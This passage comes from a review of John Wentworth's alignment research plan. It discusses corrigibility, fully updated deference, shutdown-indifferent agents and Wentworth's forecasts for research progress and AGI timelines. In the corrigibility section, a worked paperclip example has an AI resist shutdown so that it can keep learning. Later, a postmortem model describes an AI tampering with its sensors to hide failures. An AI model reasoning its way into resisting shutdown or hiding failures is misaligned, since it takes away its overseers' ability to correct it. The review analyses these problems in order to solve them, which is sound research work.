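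Wentworth replied that a good search process can create its own shortcuts. To find a path through a maze, for example, it can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to how far it has to go. The same method works for any exit. He agreed that specialized systems might lack this flexibility, but said they wouldn't be AGIs. The commenter eventually accepted that such a design was plausible, but still expected search to play a smaller role.

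The argument resumed after Wentworth's update at the end of 2025. One reader thought values are spread messily across a mind, so giving it a precise new goal might be about as hard as writing a new mind. The reader imagined editing a person to spend decades proving a famous theorem, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is simpler than human values, yet no small change to a brain seems likely to produce it. The edited person might also notice something wrong and try to undo the change.

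Another reader replied that people asked to imagine wanting something quite different can already plan for it nearly as well as for their own goals. That suggests that the planning machinery is largely separate from the goals, at least over short periods. The first reader became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems but still doubted that an edit would last while a mind kept developing. That doubt seems reasonable, because the reply shows only that a mind can adopt a goal briefly, while Wentworth's plan requires the goal to survive years of learning and reflection.

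### Why Wentworth reconsidered corrigibility

Retargeting leaves open which goal to install. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that researchers at MIRI responded to this problem in 2014 by proposing work on "corrigible" AIs, which would reliably help their programmers correct them.

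Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility. Lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like assorted tricks with no single concept behind them. MIRI had also found that formal versions of it were incompatible with maximizing expected utility, which he took as a further sign that the concept was not a real one. He expected ambitious value learning to bring some of corrigibility's major benefits anyway, because people want an AI that lets them correct it.

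Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, reversed that last argument in conversation. If people value corrigibility, then expressing human values mathematically requires expressing corrigibility too, so choosing values as the target doesn't avoid the hard mathematics. Wentworth notes that this was his own takeaway and perhaps not the point Yudkowsky intended. It made corrigibility look to Wentworth like one of the robust bottlenecks he tries to work on.

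He then went back to MIRI's results and was unimpressed. He thought people had tried a few hacks that failed and had found only one real barrier, "fully updated deference". This is a problem for the idea that an AI will accept correction if it is unsure what its goal should be. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color.

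Suppose this AI thinks red and blue are equally likely to be people's favorite color. It scores a universe of paperclips at 10 if they are that color and 0 if they aren't. It expects that if people switch it off, they will build a world with plenty of their favorite color but few paperclips, which it scores at 6. If it has to act at once, it expects a score of only 5, so it accepts shutdown. But it could also find out which color people like and then make the paperclips. Even if finding out lowers the score by a point, it can expect 9, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. The humans never wanted paperclips, but the AI was unsure only about the color, so more learning doesn't help them.

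Wentworth thought this mostly showed that MIRI had made a wrong assumption about what kind of thing the AI is. He may be right, but that doesn't tell us what to assume instead. He accepted that anyone's first idea for achieving corrigibility would probably fail because of this problem.

He was more interested in an old argument from Yudkowsky, which appears in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*. An AI that builds a second AI, and knows that it may make mistakes, faces much the same problem as human programmers. It would want the second AI to regard itself as unfinished and to welcome correction. If so, corrigibility may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, and aliens building an AI might arrive at it too. Yudkowsky was cautious about relying on this core and suggested treating it as a second line of defense, because it is hard to test whether an AI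 that seems corrigible will stay so when it becomes more intelligent.

The argument persuaded Wentworth only that corrigibility was "maybe A Thing". He was not targeting it in December 2022, and human values remained his long-term goal. He now thought the main question in choosing a target was which targets an AI's internal language can naturally express, and that this was an empirical question. The candidates included human values, corrigibility, imitating humans and "Do What I Mean". Mathematics could also help, because he would count a robust formal definition of a concept as proof that the concept is natural.

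### Circularity, and Do What I Mean

One commenter thought the argument about a second AI was circular. If corrigibility is not already a natural concept, an AI that builds another AI won't use it, and might give its creation the right values instead. The only examples of corrigibility would then be human ones, so other minds would have no reason to form the concept. The objection is a good one, because Yudkowsky's story explains why a builder who fears mistakes would want *some* protection against them but doesn't show that different builders would choose the same protection.

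Another commenter made a case for "Do What I Mean", an AI that carries out instructions as the person intended. A person giving an order compresses a detailed wish into a few words, and the AI has to expand them in the way the person expects. Any advanced agent must often turn a short, high-level description into a detailed plan, so it probably has the concepts needed to do this. Interpreting a network and aligning it would then become the same problem of translating between two sets of concepts.

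Wentworth basically accepted this argument but questioned how safe the target was. He had already guessed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that an AI could more easily express its user's intentions than human values. An AI could also understand an instruction perfectly and carry it out for someone who hasn't thought through the consequences.

### Corrigibility since 2022

In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell propose that something is corrigible to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. People usually make plans with gaps, such as deciding to hang a picture before working out how. A good tool fills many similar gaps without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that sprays flames from its handle may turn screws well, but nobody could use it in a wooden house. People also need to see what is happening and adjust, so a good drill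 lets its user feel when a screw is tight.

Nobody could therefore ask a corrigible AGI to "solve alignment". The users would have to understand the problem well enough to break it into suitable pieces, which is the work they most want to hand over.

The proposal gives the scattered lists of requirements a common theme, but it is far from a definition. Wentworth and Lorell don't know which patterns in the world make something a subproblem or a side effect, or whether visibility, correctability and a lack of side effects are enough. One reader objected that people might want a corrigible AI to do sweeping things with many side effects, and that some tool-like AIs might be hard to correct. The post starts from how humans use tools, although in 2022 Wentworth had advised theorists to start from an AI building another AI. It therefore does little to address the charge of circularity.

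In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley takes a more formal approach to one part of corrigibility. He proposes creating agents that have no preference between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times, but have ordinary preferences between outcomes that last equally long. This lack of preference differs from indifference, where slightly improving one outcome would make the agent prefer it. Such an agent shouldn't give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown, and a further condition extends this to choices under uncertainty.

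An agent with gaps of this kind has no single utility function, so the proposal fits Wentworth's suspicion that MIRI had assumed the wrong type of agent. It also offers some support for the idea that willingness to be shut down can be described simply. But Thornley designed the conditions for this purpose, so they give no reason to think an AI would form the concept unprompted. The conditions also don't cover the rest of corrigibility, such as helping people find mistakes.

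AI developers have adopted something like corrigibility as a goal. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its models to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. It gives a reason that closely resembles Yudkowsky's, which is that a model may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft's draft code for its own models places human control above finishing a task and requires the models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

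These documents show that developers want the property and can describe it in English, which is a much weaker claim than Wentworth's. A model that follows such a document well may still have learned a collection of separate habits. If researchers found a single concept of corrigibility inside it, the model could have picked it up from human writing on the subject. A better test would be to look for the concept in systems that had never read about it and see whether it still guides them in situations their training didn't cover.

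## The forecasts for alignment research and for AGI

Wentworth attached dates or odds to most parts of The Plan, and several of the deadlines have now passed.

| Date made | Claim | Probability | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | The Plan works before AGI arrives | Better than 50% | AGI, then expected around 2031–36 | Open; Wentworth lowered it to below 50% in Dec 2024 |
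| Dec 2021 (published Dec 2022) | Core concepts take 3 years, application 5 more | None given | End of 2024; end of 2029 | First milestone missed |
| Dec 2021 | Alignment gets a paradigm | None given | About Dec 2026 | Did not happen as he described |
| Dec 2022 | The field works mainly on decoding networks' internal language | 40% | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | Did not happen |
| Dec 2022 | AGI within about 5 years | 20–30% | About the end of 2027 | Open |
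| Dec 2024 | An AI winter, if reasoning models are overhyped | "Likely" | Around the end of 2025 | No winter |
| Dec 2024 | Reasoning models lead to broad self-improvement in 2–3 years | Less likely than not | Dec 2026 to Dec 2027 | Open |

### The schedule for the theory

In *The Plan*, published in December 2021, Wentworth gave his program a better than even chance of working before AGI, which he expected in perhaps 10–15 years. Privately, he estimated at the time that the work would take about eight years, with three spent on the core concepts of agent foundations and five on crossing the theory-practice gap, with some overlap. He was more cautious in public to allow for delays and bad surprises.

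He disclosed the eight-year figure only in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, when he cut it to seven because a year had passed, so outsiders have only his word for what he expected at the start. His technical reason for confidence was that the rest of agent foundations became much easier once he had a workable definition of abstraction.

On this schedule, the core concepts should have been in place by about the end of 2024. A year later, *The Plan − 2025 Update* described the search for the next foothold as "wide open, very exploratory". Wentworth and Lorell were looking in the physical world, where natural latents had given them a start, and inside trained networks, where they wanted general laws for how patterns in the data come to be represented. They understood the networks less well, although that area bears more directly on reading an AI's concepts. Practical work hadn't made up for the delay,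 since the image editor and the fluid simulator had both failed.

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth had already reported that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. If progress is proportional to productivity, they were on course to finish only a quarter to a third of the work in time. He thought they could close the gap because collaborating with Lorell had made him about three times as productive, and a working source of practical feedback might increase his productivity by a similar factor. He also said that their results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

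One reader replied a year later that the progress didn't look like much by that standard. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had each added as much to our understanding of concepts, and so doubted that a definitive theory was close. The first reader thought 10,000 was far too high. He or she ranked Wentworth's general writing on alignment third, behind Yudkowsky's and Douglas Hofstadter's, but still thought the mathematics was far from enough.

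### The paradigm that was supposed to arrive

Wentworth never expected to do everything himself, and a "crucial load-bearing part" of his view was that alignment would acquire a paradigm within about five years. He estimated the five years by "eyeballing" the rate of progress. He hoped that his "thermometer" for concepts would let researchers measure whether a network had a concept of a tree, or of human values, instead of arguing about it. He was more confident that he would have a workable paradigm himself than that anyone else would adopt it.

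By December 2022, Wentworth thought the paradigm was arriving early. One sign was that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had converged on the problem of abstraction. Interpretability researchers also seemed to be approaching it through experiments, and good work was no longer concentrated in Chris Olah's group. He therefore gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the whole field would be working mainly on the internal language of neural networks. He expected interpretability researchers to adopt his framing quickly because their experiments give them fast feedback. He also expected alignment proposals to rely less on complicated training schemes and more on directly reading and editing a network's concepts.

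The claim about the theorists has held up in part. Garrabrant later co-wrote a paper on causality between levels of abstraction, and one of his co-authors, Sam Eisenstat, developed a theory of concepts called condensation. A field survey's entry on *Natural Abstractions* lists both alongside natural latents. But it estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, which is very few for a paradigm.

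Christiano is a weaker example. A commenter on the review pointed out that he and Wentworth both worried about the mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours, but that Wentworth wanted exact definitions while Christiano's group relied more on heuristics. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, describes Christiano's research as trying to solve alignment with elaborate proofs. It expresses doubt that this will work, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and hacks.

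Another reason to discount the convergence claim is that Wentworth made it partly to bring about the convergence it described. He told a reader in 2022 that plans should depend only on what the planner can do and on what other people will predictably do anyway. He didn't expect AI companies to coordinate well, but thought they would follow research fashions. He said one way he could influence those fashions was to make it widely known that useful lines of research were converging.

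The 40% forecast did not come true. Interpretability became popular, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called it perhaps the most broadly respected direction in the field. But at the end of 2024, an organizer of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, still listed many other kinds of mainstream work, including having AIs help people supervise other AIs, demonstrating dangerous behavior to influence policy, and studying models' psychology through conversation. The encouraging 2026 results on neurons came after the deadline and from a few interpretability teams.

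Research at the companies had also been moving in a different direction for years. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment work at the leading labs, describes how OpenAI researchers set out to develop ways to supervise very capable systems. Much of what they built was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made the models more useful as products, and the history argues that a far-sighted developer with no interest in safety would have done much the same.

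Events forecast at 40% should fail to happen more often than they happen, so this miss was not a bad one. Its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The prediction about his framing did worse. In a discussion under the 2024 update, one commenter said that interpretability researchers were nowhere near ready to ask whether an AI would kill people, and were still asking questions such as whether a measure of complexity simply adds up across independent circuits in a network. Wentworth agreed about the state of the field and said that this was the problem.

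### The postmortem

By then he had given up on the field. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, in which he declares the hope of a paradigm "basically dead". He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In Wentworth's view, most of the field had settled on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He doesn't argue for this claim in the post, which is about how it could have happened, and refers doubters to earlier writing.

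Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob, are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its reports or sensors can't be trusted. She learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens many times, most of the field ends up working on projects like Bob's. But Wentworth admits that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. The model therefore explains how a field could go wrong without anyone noticing, but doesn't establish that alignment research has done so.

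He applies the same reasoning to companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will prefer the safety expert whose views seem to allow racing. *What just happened?* tells a similar story about Christiano's time at OpenAI, where people took his correct predictions and careful thinking as support for the company's strategy, and he did not publicly correct them. This is the interpretation of one insider, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and now regrets deferring to it too much.

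The postmortem's second model describes how a researcher comes to avoid a hard problem. Carol realizes that an AI might tamper with its sensors, which would hide failures and spoil the feedback that training depends on. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and "flinches away" to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, perhaps that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks arguing with the justification is useless because she will find another. The model is hard to test because a researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem would look the same from outside.

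He blames recruitment, saying that most newcomers arrive through effective altruism groups at universities and are fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, though he has only an undergraduate degree. He wants to recruit such people and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field. He has also tried training people, and now thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study. In 2022 he was much more optimistic about training, claiming that a summer program could save participants at least three years.

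Wentworth's own estimate of the chance of a good outcome fell too. In the 2024 update, he puts it "definitely below 50%", without giving a firm number, and says that he and Lorell now expect to do more of the work themselves.

Critics objected most to the contempt for easy problems. One reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization, because researchers should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that the post got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS program, and that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year. The reviewer agreed with the researcher Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway.

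The disagreement is about how valuable easy results are. A project's expected value is roughly its chance of success times the value of succeeding, so a 50% chance of something modest can beat a 1% chance of something important. Wentworth thinks easy results are worth almost nothing against a superintelligence, in which case a high success rate doesn't help. The postmortem contains no argument for this assumption, so it gives someone who disagrees little reason to change their mind.

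Even the ILIAD organizer, whose conference the post praises, thought blanket dismissals were unfair and would make it harder to win support for theory. The organizer quoted another researcher, Adam Shai, as saying that people who reject the mainstream approach must show they can do better. Mainstream methods at least find things in real networks, and critics risk settling into being outsiders who never make progress. A theorist replied that an extra person still adds more to theoretical work because so few people do it. The survey's estimate of one to ten researchers supports this, at least for natural abstractions.

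One later reviewer found the postmortem's account of streetlighting and recruitment insightful, but thought people with good taste can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without always working backwards from the final problem.

### How far away is AGI?

When a reader of the 2022 review asked whether there was still time for all this, Wentworth replied with a passage he had cut from the draft. He thought deep learning was about one advance away from human-level AI, and that the advance would have to be as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. He was extrapolating by feel from how much better recent models were than those from before 2017, and thought another improvement of the same size should reach human level. The advance's effects might take a few years to show, because transformers had needed two or three years to become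 impressive.

Wentworth gave 20–30% to AGI in about five years. Transformers had appeared roughly five years into the deep learning boom, and another five years had passed since, so he considered the next such shift slightly late. If it didn't come within another year or two, he would expect a much longer wait, which was his median scenario. He thought a shift would probably come before scaling alone reached AGI. He gave 5–10% to the main route without a shift, in which many connected GPT-style models would become more intelligent by talking to each other. He also expected the next shift to be harder than the last, but wouldn't say why, because listing the obstacles might help someone overcome them. The precaution is understandable, but it prevents readers from assessing one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait.

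Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a way to check such numbers. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will typically last about *t* more. One simple version says that if *t* years have passed without a shift, the chance of one in the next *x* years is

x / (t + x)

Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 50% chance of an equally large shift within nine years and a 25% chance within three. In 2022 *t* was five. AGI by 2027 would have required a shift within two or three years, to leave time for the lag, and the formula puts the chance of that at 2/7 to 3/8, or 29–38%. Wentworth's 20–30% is a little lower, which fits his belief that the next shift would be harder. After two more years without a shift, the same calculation gives 22–30%, so on this rule a short wait should have changed his mind only slightly.

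His forecast is hard to score because he didn't define a transformer-sized shift. He came closest to a definition when he said that diffusion models, which generate images, didn't qualify because they hadn't opened up whole new classes of applications. The obvious candidate since then is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in 2024.

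In December 2024 Wentworth was unsure whether reasoning models would reach "criticality", the point at which they could improve themselves autonomously and not just in narrow ways, perhaps with the next generation of underlying model. His median guess was that they wouldn't and that the excitement was "very overblown", though he was not very confident. If they didn't, he thought AGI was still one big shift and about ten years away, and that an AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, was likely within a year or so. If they did, he expected criticality in only two to three years. People would then have to hand much of alignment research to AI, and would be limited by their own understanding of how to align something much smarter than they are.

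For a while, the evidence favored the slower scenario. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and coding during 2025, but the gains didn't carry over to tasks such as booking a flight or organizing an event. A senior employee at an AI company said the experience had made them expect AGI later.

But the winter never came. *What just happened?* cites estimates that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production. Since Wentworth expected a winter mainly if the excitement was overblown, its absence is evidence that the excitement was justified. If, for example, he had put 60% on "overblown", with a 60% chance of a winter in that case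 and 5% otherwise, the lack of a winter would reduce the 60% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.38), or about 39%.

Opinion changed quickly in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to an update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author had been impressed by progress on very large software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. The estimate stayed below 30% partly because automating research also requires new ideas and judgments that are hard to check.

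80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also cites a surge in AI companies' revenue, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and signs that AI was starting to help build itself as evidence for shorter timelines. But it also says that AI still struggled to run a business, and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible. The evidence has moved towards Wentworth's faster scenario, and "very overblown" now seems a poor description of reasoning models. His two-to-three-year window runs from December 2026 to December 2027, so it is too early to say whether these models will reach criticality on that schedule.

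*What just happened?* also challenges the assumption behind Wentworth's slower scenario. It credits Christiano with the idea of "prosaic" AGI, which people could build without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence, and argues that events have proved him right. If so, AGI may not require the big shift that Wentworth was waiting for.

The 2025 update gives no new date for AGI. A reader asked for one and suggested a middle case of steady progress and about five years to criticality.

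### When to change strategy

These dates matter less to Wentworth than to most people, because *The Plan* says that timelines would have to fall to around 18–24 months before he changed strategy much. He would allow that long to build the best alignment method he could from whatever he then understood. He thought the work itself would take less than a year, and added time for delays, safety margins and a few attempts. Until then, he expected even partial progress on the theory to be worth more than anything else he could do. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms for finding abstractions efficient, then apply them to interpretability.

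The reasoning is sound if theory is the bottleneck and a year is enough to turn it into something usable. The second condition looks doubtful, because by the end of 2025 Wentworth still had no efficient general algorithm to start from.

The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows the date of criticality. In December 2024, Wentworth thought it might be 24–36 months away or might be a decade away. Counting back 18–24 months, he should have switched between December 2024 and mid-2026 in the first case, and carried on with theory into the 2030s in the second. His plan in the 2025 update fits the later date, as he and Lorell intended to stay on the foundations "until very late in the game". They argue that even if AI does much of the research, people will need to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. That is a good reason to keep learning, but if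 criticality comes early, they will have little time to build anything with what they have learned.
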